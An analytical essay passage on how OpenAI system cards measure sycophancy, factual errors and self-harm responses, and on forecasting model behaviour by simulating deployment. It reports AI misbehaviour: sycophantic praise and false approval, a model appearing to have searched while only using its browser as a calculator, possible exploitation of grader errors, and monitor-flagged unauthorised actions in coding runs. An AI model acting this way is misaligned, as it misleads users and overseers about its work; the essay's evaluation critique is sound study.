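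On a fixed set of prompts that could draw out sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and GPT-5's reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also examined a random sample of live responses from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

The live figures are more valuable because they come from real users' requests and do not depend on whether those users were pleased. However, they do not measure outcomes, because they cannot show whether anyone made a better decision. The card also does not establish how independent the evaluation was of the training reward. If the same grader supplied both, part of the improvement could reflect errors that the grader overlooks.

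Later cards report measurements of related problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, which the company says cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026) states that its results come from offline tests unless otherwise noted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for new default models in ChatGPT, includes tests for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy.

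The GPT-5.6 card also shows that a held-out check and a live test can disagree. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its online experiments. It released the model and said it would investigate the difference. The results could both be right, since the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult and such cases are rare in ordinary use. A short live test can easily miss rare harm, and the card gives no figures for the online result.

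The card also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on three sets of prompts. One set consists of conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. This is a sensible way to learn from complaints, but it leaves out errors that users believed. Another set is drawn from ordinary conversations about facts and doesn't depend on users noticing errors.

OpenAI has also begun to test its forecasts of how models will behave in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had a candidate model write the next reply. From these replies they estimated how common 20 kinds of misbehaviour would be, froze the estimates, and compared them with real use after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, simulation usually predicted the direction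 correctly. In 13 comparisons with OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts, simulation was right 12 times and the prompts were right 7 times.

The predicted sizes of the changes were less reliable. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

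Developers could use the same method to forecast sycophancy, and the check after release would reveal overconfident claims. But the method generates only one new reply per conversation, so it would catch an assistant that immediately praises a bad plan and miss the harm from several weeks of reassurance about an ambiguous romance.

OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. A test of false approval needs the same paired design, but OpenAI used it to study unauthorised actions.

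Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic publishes how often its assistant is sycophantic in real conversations, broken down by subject. OpenAI's live figures for GPT-5 are only relative, so a fall of 69% could mean a drop from 10% of responses to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. The GPT-5 card gives neither the starting rate nor the sample size. Both companies used language models to do the grading.

No developer of a general assistant appears to have published false approval rates for successive versions on the same failed tasks, or results from following up with users weeks after they took the assistant's advice. The companies also don't publish how heavily they weight approval against their other rewards, or how often a bad audit result has stopped a release. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but none of its system cards discussed here includes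 a figure for it.
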